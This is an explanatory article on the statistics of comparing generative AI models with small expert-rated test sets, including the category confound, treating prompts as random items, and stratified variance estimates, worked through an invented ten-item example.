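# Comparing generative models on small test sets with one example per category

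## What varies when experts compare models on a few examples

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, documents or other work in response to a written request, called a prompt. When no automatic check can tell good work from bad, people usually choose between two models by asking experts to judge their outputs. Both models answer the same prompts, and the experts rate the outputs or pick the better of each pair, ideally without knowing which model made which. The prompts cover the kinds of task that matter to whoever commissioned the comparison, such as legal memos, product photographs or news summaries. Each kind of task is a category, and a test item is one prompt together with both models' outputs. A category often has only one test item, so a claim like "model B is better at legal memos" may be based on one memo from each model.

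OpenAI's GDPval is a large, careful benchmark with a similar design. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose 44 occupations and had professionals with an average of 14 years of experience write tasks from their own work. The published part of the set has 220 tasks, five per occupation. Graders from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's outputs occasionally named the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a much smaller test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered five areas, such as graphic design and research design, with about two tasks per area, and each model had one attempt at each task.

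### Why the tests are small

Expert time is the main reason these test sets are small. A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average, and grading one comparison took over an hour. Each model answered each prompt three times and three graders judged each answer, for a total of nine comparisons per prompt and 1,980 per model. If graders did these one at a time, grading each model would take about a working year. GDPval has five tasks per occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a newer set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations GDPval lacks, so the new occupations have at most about 2.3 tasks each on average. The median GDPWorks task would take an expert four hours.

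People accept these drawbacks because tests that take less work tend to measure the wrong thing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say the 11-task test took more work than most standard benchmarks but was closer to real jobs, because the models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do.

Tests with an answer key have the same problem if experts must write the key. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts of 25 types. Law students labelled the contracts and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, at an estimated cost of around $2 million.

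Their other example, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, shows how few problems a category can have when a test takes a lot of expert work to build. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, and it had about 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues wrote. That averages thirteen per category, but some categories had fewer than three. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the full set now has 338. Errors matter more in small categories, since one faulty problem in a category of two is half the evidence. Writing more problems is slow because a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days.

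Current models can solve nearly all of the hardest problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scores 98% on Tier 4, which consists of the 43 most difficult. But even when overall scores are high, anyone comparing two models on a particular branch of mathematics may have only two problems to judge by.

### Items, outputs and raters

Suppose B's output scores two points above A's on the only legal memo in a test. B may write better legal memos, but the same gap could also arise because this memo happened to suit B, because A produced an unusually poor draft, or because these experts liked B's style more than other experts would.

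Item variation is the amount by which the true difference between two models changes from one test item to another. In GDPval, for example, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better on tasks in pure text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did better on tasks involving PDFs, spreadsheets or slides. So if the only accounting item in a test requires a written explanation, it will tend to favour GPT-5, and if it requires a formatted workbook, it will tend to favour Claude. Neither result would be much evidence of which model is better at accounting. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others, so the file format may not explain the whole difference. *PromptSplit* (2026) makes the general point for image and text models that a single overall score can hide differences that depend on the prompt.

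Item variation here depends on whether a prompt is harder for one model than for the other, rather than on its overall difficulty. A prompt that is hard for both models lowers both scores and may leave the difference between them unchanged.

Output variation is the change in quality when the same model answers the same prompt again. Generative models normally pick their words or pixels partly at random, so a second run gives a different answer, and sometimes a much worse one. In *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026), a Claude model reviewed the same 104-page document on heat pipes twice, from the same prompt. A language model judge counted 20 hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in one review and 9 in the other, though both covered the same share of the points they should have covered. For a longer document, the counts were 47 and 79. Some of the differences may come from the judge,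 which read each review only once. Someone who saw only the heat-pipe review with 20 hallucinations would have thought worse of the model than someone who saw only the other.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "prediction noise" and notes that being able to measure it directly is unusual. A person can't forget an earlier attempt, and a doctor can't undo a treatment to try it again, but a model can answer the same prompt many times. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, can make the model repeat itself exactly. This mostly hides the problem, because the fixed output was itself one draw among many.

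Repeating the same prompts shows how much the outputs vary, but not how the result would change with other prompts. Wang calls this second source of variation "data noise", and one can only infer it from the spread across items. Wang estimated both sources for a very large number of model pairs and found that, when two models answer the same questions, variation in the outputs is typically larger than data noise. Most of the tests had checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether the same holds for memos and photographs that experts rate by judgment.

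Rater variation is how much experts differ in severity, taste and consistency when they judge the same output. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), three people independently scored the conclusions of the same data analyses and broadly agreed, but one was slightly more generous than the other two. This difference in severity does little harm to a comparison of two models if the generous rater scores both, because adding half a point to each score leaves the gap between them unchanged. Differences in taste can change the result, since a rater who cares about layout will favour whichever model has the better layout. In GDPval, two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time, even though they were experienced in the relevant occupation and had an hour or more for each judgment.

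A single rater's scores also change over time. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports on an annotator who scored some images a second time after six months. The agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on weighted kappa, a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Most of the changes were by one level, which is as large as many of the differences between models that such ratings have to detect. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, surveyed two decades of criticism of how generated text is evaluated and found that human evaluations vary a great deal and rarely replicate, in part because researchers document them poorly.

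### Ten categories with one prompt each

Suppose models A and B each produce one output for each of ten prompts, one prompt from each of ten categories. Three experts rate all twenty outputs from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The difference between the models on a prompt is each expert's rating of B minus their rating of A, averaged over the three experts. For instance, the difference is 1/3 when two experts rate the outputs equally and the third rates B one point higher.

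| Item | Category | B minus A, average of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal memo | 1/3 |
| 2 | News summary | 2/3 |
| 3 | Product photograph | −1/3 |
| 4 | Slide deck | 1 |
| 5 | Cover letter | 1/3 |
| 6 | Floor plan | −2/3 |
| 7 | Data chart | 2/3 |
| 8 | Recipe | 1/3 |
| 9 | Contract translation | −1/3 |
| 10 | Event poster | 4 |

B comes out ahead on seven items and A on three. The mean difference is the sum of the differences divided by the number of items, n:

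d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n = 6 / 10 = 0.60

So B seems better by a little over half a point. This is a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each shared item rather than two separate averages. Wang explains the advantage with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's may have been easier. Exam difficulty can't explain the gap if both students took the same exam.

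A mean of 0.60 is only an estimate. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, treats every evaluation as an experiment that produces a noisy estimate of some underlying quantity. The other basic statistics describe how noisy that estimate is.

The standard deviation, s, measures how far the individual differences typically lie from their mean. One takes each item's distance from the mean, squares it, adds up the squares, divides by n − 1 and takes the square root:

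s = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ] = √(15.29 / 9) = 1.30

(Bowyer and colleagues divide by n − 1, as here. Wang divides by n, which would give 1.24. With hundreds of items nobody would notice.)

A standard deviation of 1.30 is odd for a list in which nine of the ten numbers lie between −2/3 and 1, and it is due to the event poster. The poster's difference lies 3.4 points from the mean, and the square of that deviation makes up about three quarters of the 15.29 total. The poster also contributes 4 of the 6 points in the sum used to calculate the mean. The largest possible difference on a scale from 1 to 7 is 6, so the experts must have thought A's poster much worse than B's. B may really be that much better at posters, the prompt may have contained something unusual that A handles badly, or A may have had one bad run. We can't tell which from the ten numbers, and we need to check separately whether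 B still leads without the poster.

The standard error turns the spread of the items into the uncertainty of their mean:

SE = s / √n = 1.30 / 3.16 = 0.41

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from item to item, while the standard error measures how much the mean would typically shift if someone reran the test with ten new items of the same sort. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so using four times as many items halves it. The formula is valid only if the items are independent, so ten prompts about the same contract would not count as ten.

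A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true mean difference. In its simplest form it is

d̄ ± 1.96 × SE

for a confidence level of 95%. If one repeated the test many times with fresh items and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals should contain the true value. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that means of many independent items follow closely. This is the central limit theorem, the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper, and as the title warns, the simple interval is unreliable when the items are few.

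The p-value approaches the same uncertainty from the other side. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the models did not differ. To find it, one divides the mean by its standard error,

T = d̄ / SE

and asks how often chance alone would push T that far from zero in either direction. By convention many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Wang has a simple case where it is nowhere near. Of 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52, each on a random selection. The number right would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a gap of 2 is unremarkable, and the p-value comes to about 0.8. This doesn't mean that the models have an 80% chance of being equally good. The calculation starts by assuming that they are, and so can't give the probability of it.

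For the invented comparison, T is about 1.5. If A and B did not differ, how rare such a value would be depends on the distribution we assume the ten differences come from. A normal distribution is a doubtful choice because one of the differences is 4.

The last notion, power, belongs to the planning of a test. It is the probability that the test will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. For a large test at the 0.05 level, and a true difference δ in B's favour, a good approximation is

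power ≈ Φ(δ / SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. With a standard error of 0.41, a true difference of one full point gives a power of about 0.68, so the test would find it roughly two times in three. For a true difference of half a point the power falls to about 0.23. Ten items make both figures rough, but a test of this size and spread would usually miss a half-point advantage that was really there.

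## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

The first step is to decide what to claim about A and B. The standard error of 0.41 matters if the claim is about how they will compare on future work. It is the wrong figure for a claim about only the ten prompts already tested, and it doesn't help determine which model makes better data charts.

In the invented comparison, item 7 is the data chart and item 3 is the product photograph. People could draw any of these conclusions from the results:

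| Claim | Estimate from the ten items | Can one item per category support it? |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A on these ten prompts | mean of 0.60 | Yes, though one output per prompt leaves some doubt |
| B beats A on tasks of this general kind | mean of 0.60, standard error 0.41 | In principle, but this particular result is weak |
| B beats A on data charts | 2/3, from one chart | No, unless there is other evidence that chart prompts hardly differ |
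| B's advantage is larger on data charts than on product photographs | 2/3 − (−1/3) = 1 | No, unless the same is true of charts and photographs |

A little algebra shows why. One can split the difference on item i into four parts:

dᵢ = δ + cᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here δ is B's average advantage across all tasks of the general kind, cᵢ is B's extra advantage or disadvantage in the item's category, uᵢ is the further effect of the particular prompt within that category, and eᵢ is chance variation from the outputs and the raters. Item variation is cᵢ and uᵢ together.

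If the claim concerns only the ten prompts, the items are fixed. It doesn't matter whether the event poster was unusual, because the claim covers only that poster. The only uncertainty comes from e. An office that sends the same ten requests to a model every month could reasonably think of them this way. An even narrower claim, that these three experts rated these particular outputs of B 0.60 points higher on average, is true and needs no test. But to say that B would usually win on the ten prompts, one needs more outputs for each prompt.

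If the ten prompts stand for a larger population of possible prompts, the items are random. The target is then δ alone, and c and u count as noise. They partly cancel out in the mean, and one can roughly estimate their size from the spread of the ten differences, so it is possible to calculate a standard error even with one item per category. The only problem with the invented result is that its mean is just about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

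For data charts, the target is δ + c₇, but the test measures δ + c₇ + u₇ + e₇ = 2/3. More experts and more outputs would shrink e₇ but leave u₇ unchanged, because the prompt would be the same. One chart is also not enough to estimate how large u₇ might be, because the formula for the standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is zero when n = 1.

The comparison of charts with photographs has this problem twice. The target is c₇ − c₃, and the test gives

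(c₇ − c₃) + (u₇ − u₃) + (e₇ − e₃) = 1

Suppose luck played no part, so both e terms are zero. The same scores could still arise in two ways. B might be 2/3 of a point better on every data chart and 1/3 of a point worse on every product photograph. Or B might be 1/6 of a point better on average in both categories, with a chart prompt that happened to help it by half a point and a photograph prompt that happened to hurt it by half a point.

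### The category confound

Kay and Richter (1977) often found this problem in social psychology and named it in *The Category-Confound*. It occurs when researchers use one member of a category to represent the whole category. In their example, one man and one woman run an experiment on whether the experimenter's sex affects participants. Any difference in participants' behavior could be due to the experimenters' sex or to anything else that distinguishes those two people. The researchers can't generalize beyond the pair. They also can't run the appropriate significance test, which would need to account for variation among men and among women. Kay and Richter thought that a large enough sample from each category would solve the problem in most cases.

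Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argued that the functional sample size of such an experiment is one, however many participants take part. With 500 participants, the researchers would learn very precisely how people react to Albert and to Trixie, but they would still have only one man and one woman. Similarly, having thirty experts rate the data chart would give a precise measurement of only that chart.

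When there is one item per category, we don't know that the category had any effect in the experiment. People usually describe this as a problem of generalization, but Wells and Windschitl thought it was more basic, because asking whether an effect would occur elsewhere assumes that it occurred in the experiment.

Research on child witnesses shows how using one example per category can lead to conflicting results. Several teams filmed one witness of each age, or occasionally two, giving the same scripted testimony, and asked people acting as jurors how credible the witness was. Some found that children were less credible than adults, some found no difference, and some found that children of six to eight were more credible. Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) instead used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, with seven different jurors for each witness. Credibility varied much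 more within the age groups than between them. An eight-year-old picked at random had about an even chance of seeming more credible than an adult picked at random, so studies with only one or two witnesses of each age could easily disagree.

Wells and Windschitl attribute the variation to the witnesses themselves, such as how confident they seemed or their tone of voice. Some of it must have come from the jurors, since each witness had a different group of seven. But the contradictory results of the earlier studies also suggest that the choice of witness mattered a lot.

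With one witness per group, a study can even get the direction of a real difference wrong. To illustrate this, Wells and Windschitl shifted the adults' scores upwards until the adults really were more credible and the two groups overlapped by about half. If the scores are evenly spread, the child is more credible than the adult in 21 of the 14 × 14 = 196 possible pairs, or 10.7%. When the overlap is 71%, this rises to 45 pairs, or nearly 23%. More jurors would not prevent the error, and would make the wrong result more likely to be significant. So a large panel of experts could show conclusively that B's advantage was bigger on this chart than on this photograph, when the reverse was true of charts and photographs in general.

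Even a large difference, such as B's four-point win on the event poster, is weak evidence that B is better at event posters in general. In the witness study, someone who happened to pick the most credible child and the least credible adult would have found a very large difference even if the age groups did not differ.

### What sharing a prompt solves

Model comparisons have a big advantage over the studies of child witnesses because both models can answer the same prompt. Wells and Windschitl exempt experiments of this sort from their criticism. In one study they describe, all participants look at the same face, but some judge it in relation to themselves and others in relation to other people. The face can't explain a difference between the two groups, because both saw it. The result may still not hold for other faces.

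Likewise, an easier prompt can't explain B's win on the data chart, because both models got the same one. But the prompt is confounded with its category, because it is the only chart prompt in the set. We can say that B did better than A on this prompt, but not that it did so because the prompt asked for a chart.

If B's advantage is claimed to depend on the category, the claim is about an interaction. Wells and Windschitl noticed that researchers tend to worry less about having a single example when they find an interaction. They imagine a man and a woman, Stan and Mary, who each stand in the aisle of a shopping mall. Male shoppers leave more room around Stan than around Mary, while female shoppers leave the same room around both. Wells and Windschitl agree that this pattern makes it harder to think of an explanation other than Stan's sex, since one would expect women to avoid him too if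 he just looked unfriendly. But they don't accept that his sex must be the explanation, because the researchers observed shoppers only around Stan and Mary and don't know how they would behave around other men and women.

B's lead on the chart and its deficit on the photograph may come from details of the two prompts rather than from a general strength with numbers and weakness with images. Perhaps the chart prompt specified a colour scheme that A ignored, and the photograph prompt asked for a reflective surface that B handles badly. A different chart and a different photograph might have reversed the pattern.

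### Why people miss the problem

Wells and Windschitl tested whether psychologists notice the category confound. They emailed a description of an invented study to people at three universities, and 48 psychology faculty, 72 graduate students and 106 undergraduates replied. In the invented study, a researcher's male and female accomplices asked 1,020 people for directions. The man got directions from 88% of the people he asked and the woman from 57%. The researcher concluded that the gender of the person asking affects whether people help.

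About half of the recipients read about "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", while the others read about Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Everyone rated how valid the conclusion was and listed any flaws in the method.

| Group | Noticed the flaw when the text gave only the category | Noticed it when the text gave the names |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 0% | 8% |
| Graduate students | under 10% | 46% |
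| Faculty | 8% | 63% |

So 92% of the faculty who read the first version missed the problem, even though they had been looking for flaws and the text made it clear that there was one man and one woman. The names also lowered faculty and graduate students' validity ratings, but undergraduates' ratings did not fall significantly. About 40% of the faculty who received the email did not reply, and those who did may not be typical. Still, it would be strange if the ones who bothered to answer were unusually careless.

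A simple check when comparing models is to replace the name of the category with a description of the item. "B is better at data charts" becomes "B made a better chart of regional sales from one spreadsheet". The evidence for both sentences is the same, but few people would choose a model for all their charts based on the second.

Those who noticed the flaw usually didn't say how many more people the study needed, and those who did almost always said one or two. Wells and Windschitl show why that is too few. Suppose children and adults are equally credible on average and a researcher picks two of each. There is a one in three chance that both children will seem more credible than both adults, or the other way round. With enough jurors, the difference would look reliable. A comparison of two chart prompts with two photograph prompts could mislead in the same way.

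### Clark's argument for random items

The psychologist Herbert Clark made the general case for treating items as random in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. He was writing about experiments with words. In a typical one, participants see strings of letters and decide as fast as they can whether each is an English word, and the researcher compares their reaction times for, say, nouns and verbs. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarize his reasoning. Set out step by step, it goes roughly like this:

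1. The researcher wants to make a claim about nouns and verbs in general, and not only about the ones in the experiment.
2. The words in the experiment are only some of the words that the researcher could have used.
3. Words have peculiarities that affect how people respond to them.
4. All responses to the same word share its peculiarities, so they are not independent of each other.
5. A test that treats only the participants as random allows for the chance that other participants would respond differently, but not for the chance that other words would give a different result.

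A test of the general claim must therefore allow for variation among words as well as among participants. Otherwise, researchers will too often mistake peculiarities of the words they chose for a difference between nouns and verbs. The same argument applies to a comparison of models, with prompts in place of words and experts in place of participants.

Barr and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with cat food. Each day for 28 days, an expert gives a cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening, and finds that the cats eat more of the second recipe. A simple test on the 56 meals gives a p-value of 0.09, which is at least suggestive. But there are only seven cats, each tested on four days, so there is much less evidence about what cats in general prefer than the number of meals suggests.

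A cat with a big appetite does little harm to the comparison, because it eats more of both recipes. But if three of the seven cats are unusually fond of the second recipe, that recipe will seem better than it is, and measuring the same cats for another month won't correct this. The event poster may likewise strongly favor one of the models.

The premises of Clark's argument don't always hold. Someone who only wants to know about the ten prompts rejects the first premise and can treat the items as fixed. The third can also fail. Wells and Windschitl accept that in some cases it is implausible that the members of a category differ in any way that matters, and they don't ask for proof. But it is hard to think of a category of expert-rated work for which that would be a safe assumption.

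Clark's argument strongly influenced research on language but had much less influence elsewhere. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) wrote that social psychologists seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, despite many warnings. They showed that ignoring either participants or stimuli as a source of variation can substantially bias the results.

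### Matched items

Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that many researchers had misunderstood Clark. Researchers commonly ran one test across participants and another across items, and accepted a result if both were significant. Raaijmakers and colleagues pointed out that Clark had not recommended this and that it has no sound basis. They also argued that in many experiments the test across participants is the correct one, and that a separate test across items is unnecessary when the researcher has controlled the variation among items by matching or counterbalancing them. Counterbalancing means using each item in both conditions with different participants. Schuurman (2011) gives the same advice in seminar slides, but adds that the matching or counterbalancing has to be done carefully.

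This seems to help model comparisons, because giving both models the same prompt matches the two items about as closely as possible. If that were enough, one could run the test across experts, and a large panel would make up for having only ten prompts.

But it isn't enough if the claim is about tasks in general, because a shared prompt may still suit one model more than the other. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments in which the same items or participants appear in both conditions. They found that an analysis could produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives if it let those items or participants differ in overall level but not in the size of the effect. In the cat-food example, such an analysis allows for big appetites but ignores preferences. The paired comparison of the ten averaged differences avoids this problem because the spread of those differences includes the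 preferences.

In *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers (2003) discussed, among other objections, what happens when only some of the items in a counterbalanced experiment show the effect. The invented comparison may well be such a case, with a big effect on one prompt and small effects in both directions on the others.

Matching prompts also limits what the results apply to. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on R-bloggers, makes this point in reply to Raaijmakers and colleagues about any design that restricts the items a researcher can sample. For example, chart prompts and photograph prompts would be more comparable if all of them were short, in English and free of attachments, but the result would then apply only to prompts like these, which may not be the ones that people need help with.

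### One message per experiment

Researchers who study persuasion had a similar dispute in the 1980s. An experiment on whether statistics make an argument more convincing might use one argument, with and without statistics. Jackson and Jacobs proposed in 1983 that each experiment should use several messages and treat them as random. Morley preferred to use one message per experiment and combine the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. Hunter, Hamilton and Allen also defended single-message experiments. In *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages*, Jackson, O'Keefe and Jacobs (1988) replied to Morley that using several messages in one experiment was more dependable, efficient and practical. They also rejected the charge that experimenters who design several messages will inevitably bias the results.

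The defence of single messages makes sense if the other experiments take place. Suppose fifty law firms each compare A and B on one of their own memos and publish the difference. Each firm would learn little about memos from its own test, but together they would have results for fifty memos. In practice, people who compare models for their own use rarely publish the results, and developers may replace both models before enough tests accumulate. Users of a single-item test will then have no other evidence.

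Anyone who combines such tests has to consider the number of examples in each, as well as the number of participants. Wells and Windschitl imagine one experiment with 300 participants that compares a male speaker with a female speaker, and another with 150 participants that uses 15 speakers of each sex. A standard meta-analysis would give the first experiment twice as much weight because it has twice as many participants. They argue that the second should get at least as much weight as the first.

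### Items chosen by hand

*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (2025), a tutorial for psychologists, describes the stimuli in an experiment as "only a random sample of the stimuli we could have presented". This is rarely true of prompts, which people usually think up or pick from past work because they seem suitable.

In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's reasoning to other things researchers hold constant, such as the task and the study's location. One objection to Yarkoni is that it makes no sense to treat items as random draws from a population when a researcher picked them by hand and often no clear population exists.

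Wells and Windschitl had already answered a version of this, drawing on earlier work by David Kenny. They say that statistics does not require researchers to select stimuli at random to treat them as random in the analysis. Researchers hardly ever select participants at random either, and nobody takes this as a reason to ignore the differences between participants.

This is a good reason to treat items as random rather than fixed when the claim is general. Treating hand-picked prompts as fixed would leave the variation among prompts out of the calculation without making a claim about other prompts any safer. However, the standard error doesn't cover every possible problem, because it reflects only how much the chosen prompts differ from each other. If whoever chose them tends to favour one model, all of the prompts may favour that model too, and the standard error won't show it.

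Some evidence suggests that researchers could do this without meaning to. *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science* cites a study by Forster in which researchers looked through the words for an experiment and accurately predicted how quickly participants would react to them. The article recommends automatic randomization to remove this source of bias. Someone who has used B every day for six months probably has a sense of which requests it handles well, and these may come to mind first. Writing more prompts would not correct this if the same person wrote them all.

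Trying to choose a typical prompt can also go wrong. Wells and Windschitl give the example of comparing rock with classical music by playing the Rolling Stones and Beethoven, who seem typical but may be closer to the ideal of their kind than to the average. A tester who looks for a typical legal memo may similarly choose a textbook case with clear facts and one question, when most real requests are messier.

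A general claim based on ten hand-picked prompts requires two inferences. The first is from those ten to other prompts that the same person might have chosen in the same way, and the standard error applies here. The second is from all such prompts to the tasks that people will give the models. This one is a matter of judgment, and readers can assess it only if they know how the tester chose the prompts.

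### Writing down the claim before the test

Barr and colleagues call an analysis confirmatory if the researchers decide on their hypotheses in advance and let the data influence the analysis as little as possible. This is especially important with ten categories, because the preferred model will nearly always do strikingly well in at least one. The following steps take about an hour and are best done before anyone has seen an output.

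1. Write down the decision that depends on the result, such as which model an office will use next year and for what work.
2. Write the claim in one sentence, and then write it again with descriptions of the actual prompts in place of the categories. If the second version would be enough for the decision, the items are fixed. If not, they are random.
3. For random items, describe the population of tasks clearly enough that a colleague could say whether a given task belongs to it. The description should cover where the tasks come from, the period, the languages and file types, and anything left out.
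4. Decide how much each category counts. An equal average over ten categories is a poor guide for an office where half the work is legal memos. But if memos get half the weight and there is only one memo, half the result depends on a single prompt.
5. Say how the prompts will be chosen. If there is a list of past tasks, draw from it at random. If somebody has to write the prompts, it should preferably be someone who hasn't used either model much.
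6. Say whether the claim is about the first output from each model or its usual output, and whether it is about these experts or experts like them.
7. Pick one main claim and the number that will measure it. List any other comparisons as descriptions of the results, so that nobody later presents them as tests.

For the invented comparison, the written claim might read as follows:

> We want to know whether to use A or B for the office's work next year. Our claim is that experts in the relevant fields would rate B's first output higher than A's on average, across the requests that staff made between January and June, with equal weight for each of the ten kinds of work. We will leave out requests that contain confidential client data. We will draw one request of each kind at random and measure the mean difference in ratings. We will report the results for each kind of work but will not draw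 conclusions about any single kind.

If the office needs to choose a model specifically for data charts, the last sentence isn't enough, and the office should add more chart requests before the test begins.

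## Spreading test items over categories

The office in the invented comparison planned to draw one past request for each of its ten kinds of work. It could instead have drawn two requests for each of five kinds, or five for each of two kinds. The best choice depends on whether the office needs one overall result or a result for each kind.

### Many categories or several items in each

Suppose a test has C categories with m items each, for a total of N = Cm, and that the categories are themselves a sample of the categories it could have used. The difference between the models on item k of category j has the same four parts as before:

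dⱼₖ = δ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ + eⱼₖ

Let V be the variance of c, the between-category variance, and let W be the variance of u and e together, the within-category variance.

1. All m items in a category share the same c, so averaging them leaves its variance at V. The u and e parts differ from item to item, so averaging divides their variance by m. The average for one category therefore has variance V + W/m.
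2. The overall mean is the average of C independent category averages, which divides the variance by C:

Var(d̄) = V/C + W/(Cm) = (mV + W)/N

For a fixed N, this grows with m unless V is zero, so one item per category gives the most precise overall mean. We learn less from a second legal memo than we would from a first recipe, because both memos share whatever is peculiar to legal memos.

How much this matters depends on V and W. The ten invented differences have a variance of 1.70, which is an estimate of V + W, but they don't show how to divide it. These are the standard errors for ten items under two possible divisions:

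| Design | V = 0.7, W = 1.0 | V = 0.2, W = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten categories, one item each | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Five categories, two items each | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Two categories, five items each | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If the categories are fairly similar, we lose little by using five of them. But we can't tell which column applies from a test with one item per category, because it doesn't measure variation within categories.

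The formula also assumes that the categories are a sample from a larger set. The office's claim was only about its own ten kinds of work, so its categories are fixed, even though the requests within them are random. The office can't drop five categories, because it would learn nothing about them.

### One unit per stratum

Survey statisticians have long used the office's design. They divide a population into groups called strata, draw a sample from each, and weight each stratum's result by its size. *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977) explains that the variance of the resulting mean depends only on variation within strata. Differences between strata don't add to the variance because every stratum is in the sample.

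Cochran gives an example of estimating the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. With a simple random sample, the standard error is about 2.4 million people. Drawing 12 from the 16 largest cities and 12 from the other 48 reduces the standard error to about 1.0 million.

The more finely one divides the population, the more alike the members of each stratum should be, and the extreme is a single unit per stratum. The US Consumer Expenditure Surveys do this. Ash (2022), in *Evaluating the First-Stage Sample Design*, describes how statisticians group counties into areas, put areas with similar spending into the same stratum, and select one area from each. (The largest metropolitan areas are always in the sample.)

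The difficulty is in knowing how precise the result is. With fixed categories of equal weight and one item each, the variance of the mean is

Var(d̄) = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_C) / C²

where each W is the variance within one category. One needs at least two items from a category to estimate its W.

No formula can get around this without an assumption, because the ten invented differences fit two opposite explanations. If the difference between the models is the same on every prompt within a category, W is zero everywhere and 0.60 is exactly right for these ten kinds of work. If B's average advantage is the same in all ten categories, the whole spread comes from the particular prompts, outputs and raters, and the standard error is about 0.41.

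The ordinary standard error of 0.41 in effect assumes that B's average advantage is the same in every category. If the true category means μ differ, the expected value of the ordinary variance estimate is

true variance + Σ(μⱼ − μ̄)² / [C(C − 1)]

so it tends to be too large. Pashley and Miratrix (2017), in *Insights on Variance Estimation for Blocked and Matched Pairs Designs*, set out this result for experiments in which researchers divide participants into similar groups, or blocks, and treat one member of each pair. They also explain why statisticians had seemed to disagree about it. The ordinary estimate is too large on average if the blocks are fixed, but correct on average if the blocks are a random sample from a large population of blocks. The excess disappears when the true effect is the same in every block, which, as *On mitigating the analytical limitations of finely stratified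 experiments* (2017) notes, also holds for equal-sized blocks larger than pairs.

With V = 0.7 and W = 1.0, the office's true standard error would be √(1.0/10) = 0.32 rather than 0.41. With V = 0.2 and W = 1.5, it would be 0.39. Overestimating the standard error makes the office more likely to miss a real difference, but not more likely to raise a false alarm.

The excess can be very small. *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) reports simulations based on published experiments, using a test that should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. The rate for the ordinary version of the test was close to 5% in most cases, but it was 3.9% and 2.8% in two of the more noticeable exceptions. Effects in those experiments did not vary much from pair to pair, while B's advantage may vary a lot more between posters and floor plans.

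### Pairing similar categories

The traditional remedy is to collapse the strata: one merges similar strata, usually in pairs, and treats the two items in a pair as if they came from a single stratum. With C categories of equal weight, the calculation has three steps:

1. Put the categories into pairs.
2. Subtract one item's difference from the other's within each pair, and square the result.
3. Add up the squares, take the square root and divide by C.

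If we pair neighbouring categories in the invented comparison, we get this:

| Pair | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|
| Legal memo, news summary | −1/3 | 0.11 |
| Product photograph, slide deck | −4/3 | 1.78 |
| Cover letter, floor plan | 1 | 1.00 |
| Data chart, recipe | 1/3 | 0.11 |
| Contract translation, event poster | −13/3 | 18.78 |

The squares sum to 21.78, so

SE = √21.78 / 10 = 0.47

compared with the ordinary 0.41. The pair with the poster accounts for 86% of the sum.

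The method works to the extent that the two categories in a pair have the same true mean, because then the gap between them is due only to variation within the categories, which is what we want to measure. Otherwise, the squared gap also includes the squared difference between their true means. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (Mosaferi, 2015) gives the resulting bias for C categories as Σ(μ₁ − μ₂)²/C², summed over the pairs. This bias is never negative, so collapsing also tends to give too large a standard error.

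Neighbours in our table have little in common, so we have no reason to expect B's advantage on cover letters to resemble its advantage on floor plans. A more sensible pairing might put legal memos with contract translations, news summaries with cover letters, product photographs with event posters, slide decks with data charts, and the two leftover categories, floor plans and recipes, together. This pairing gives 0.45. Averaging the collapsed variance over every possible pairing gives exactly the ordinary variance, so collapsing improves on the ordinary standard error only if the pairs are more alike than random pairs would be.

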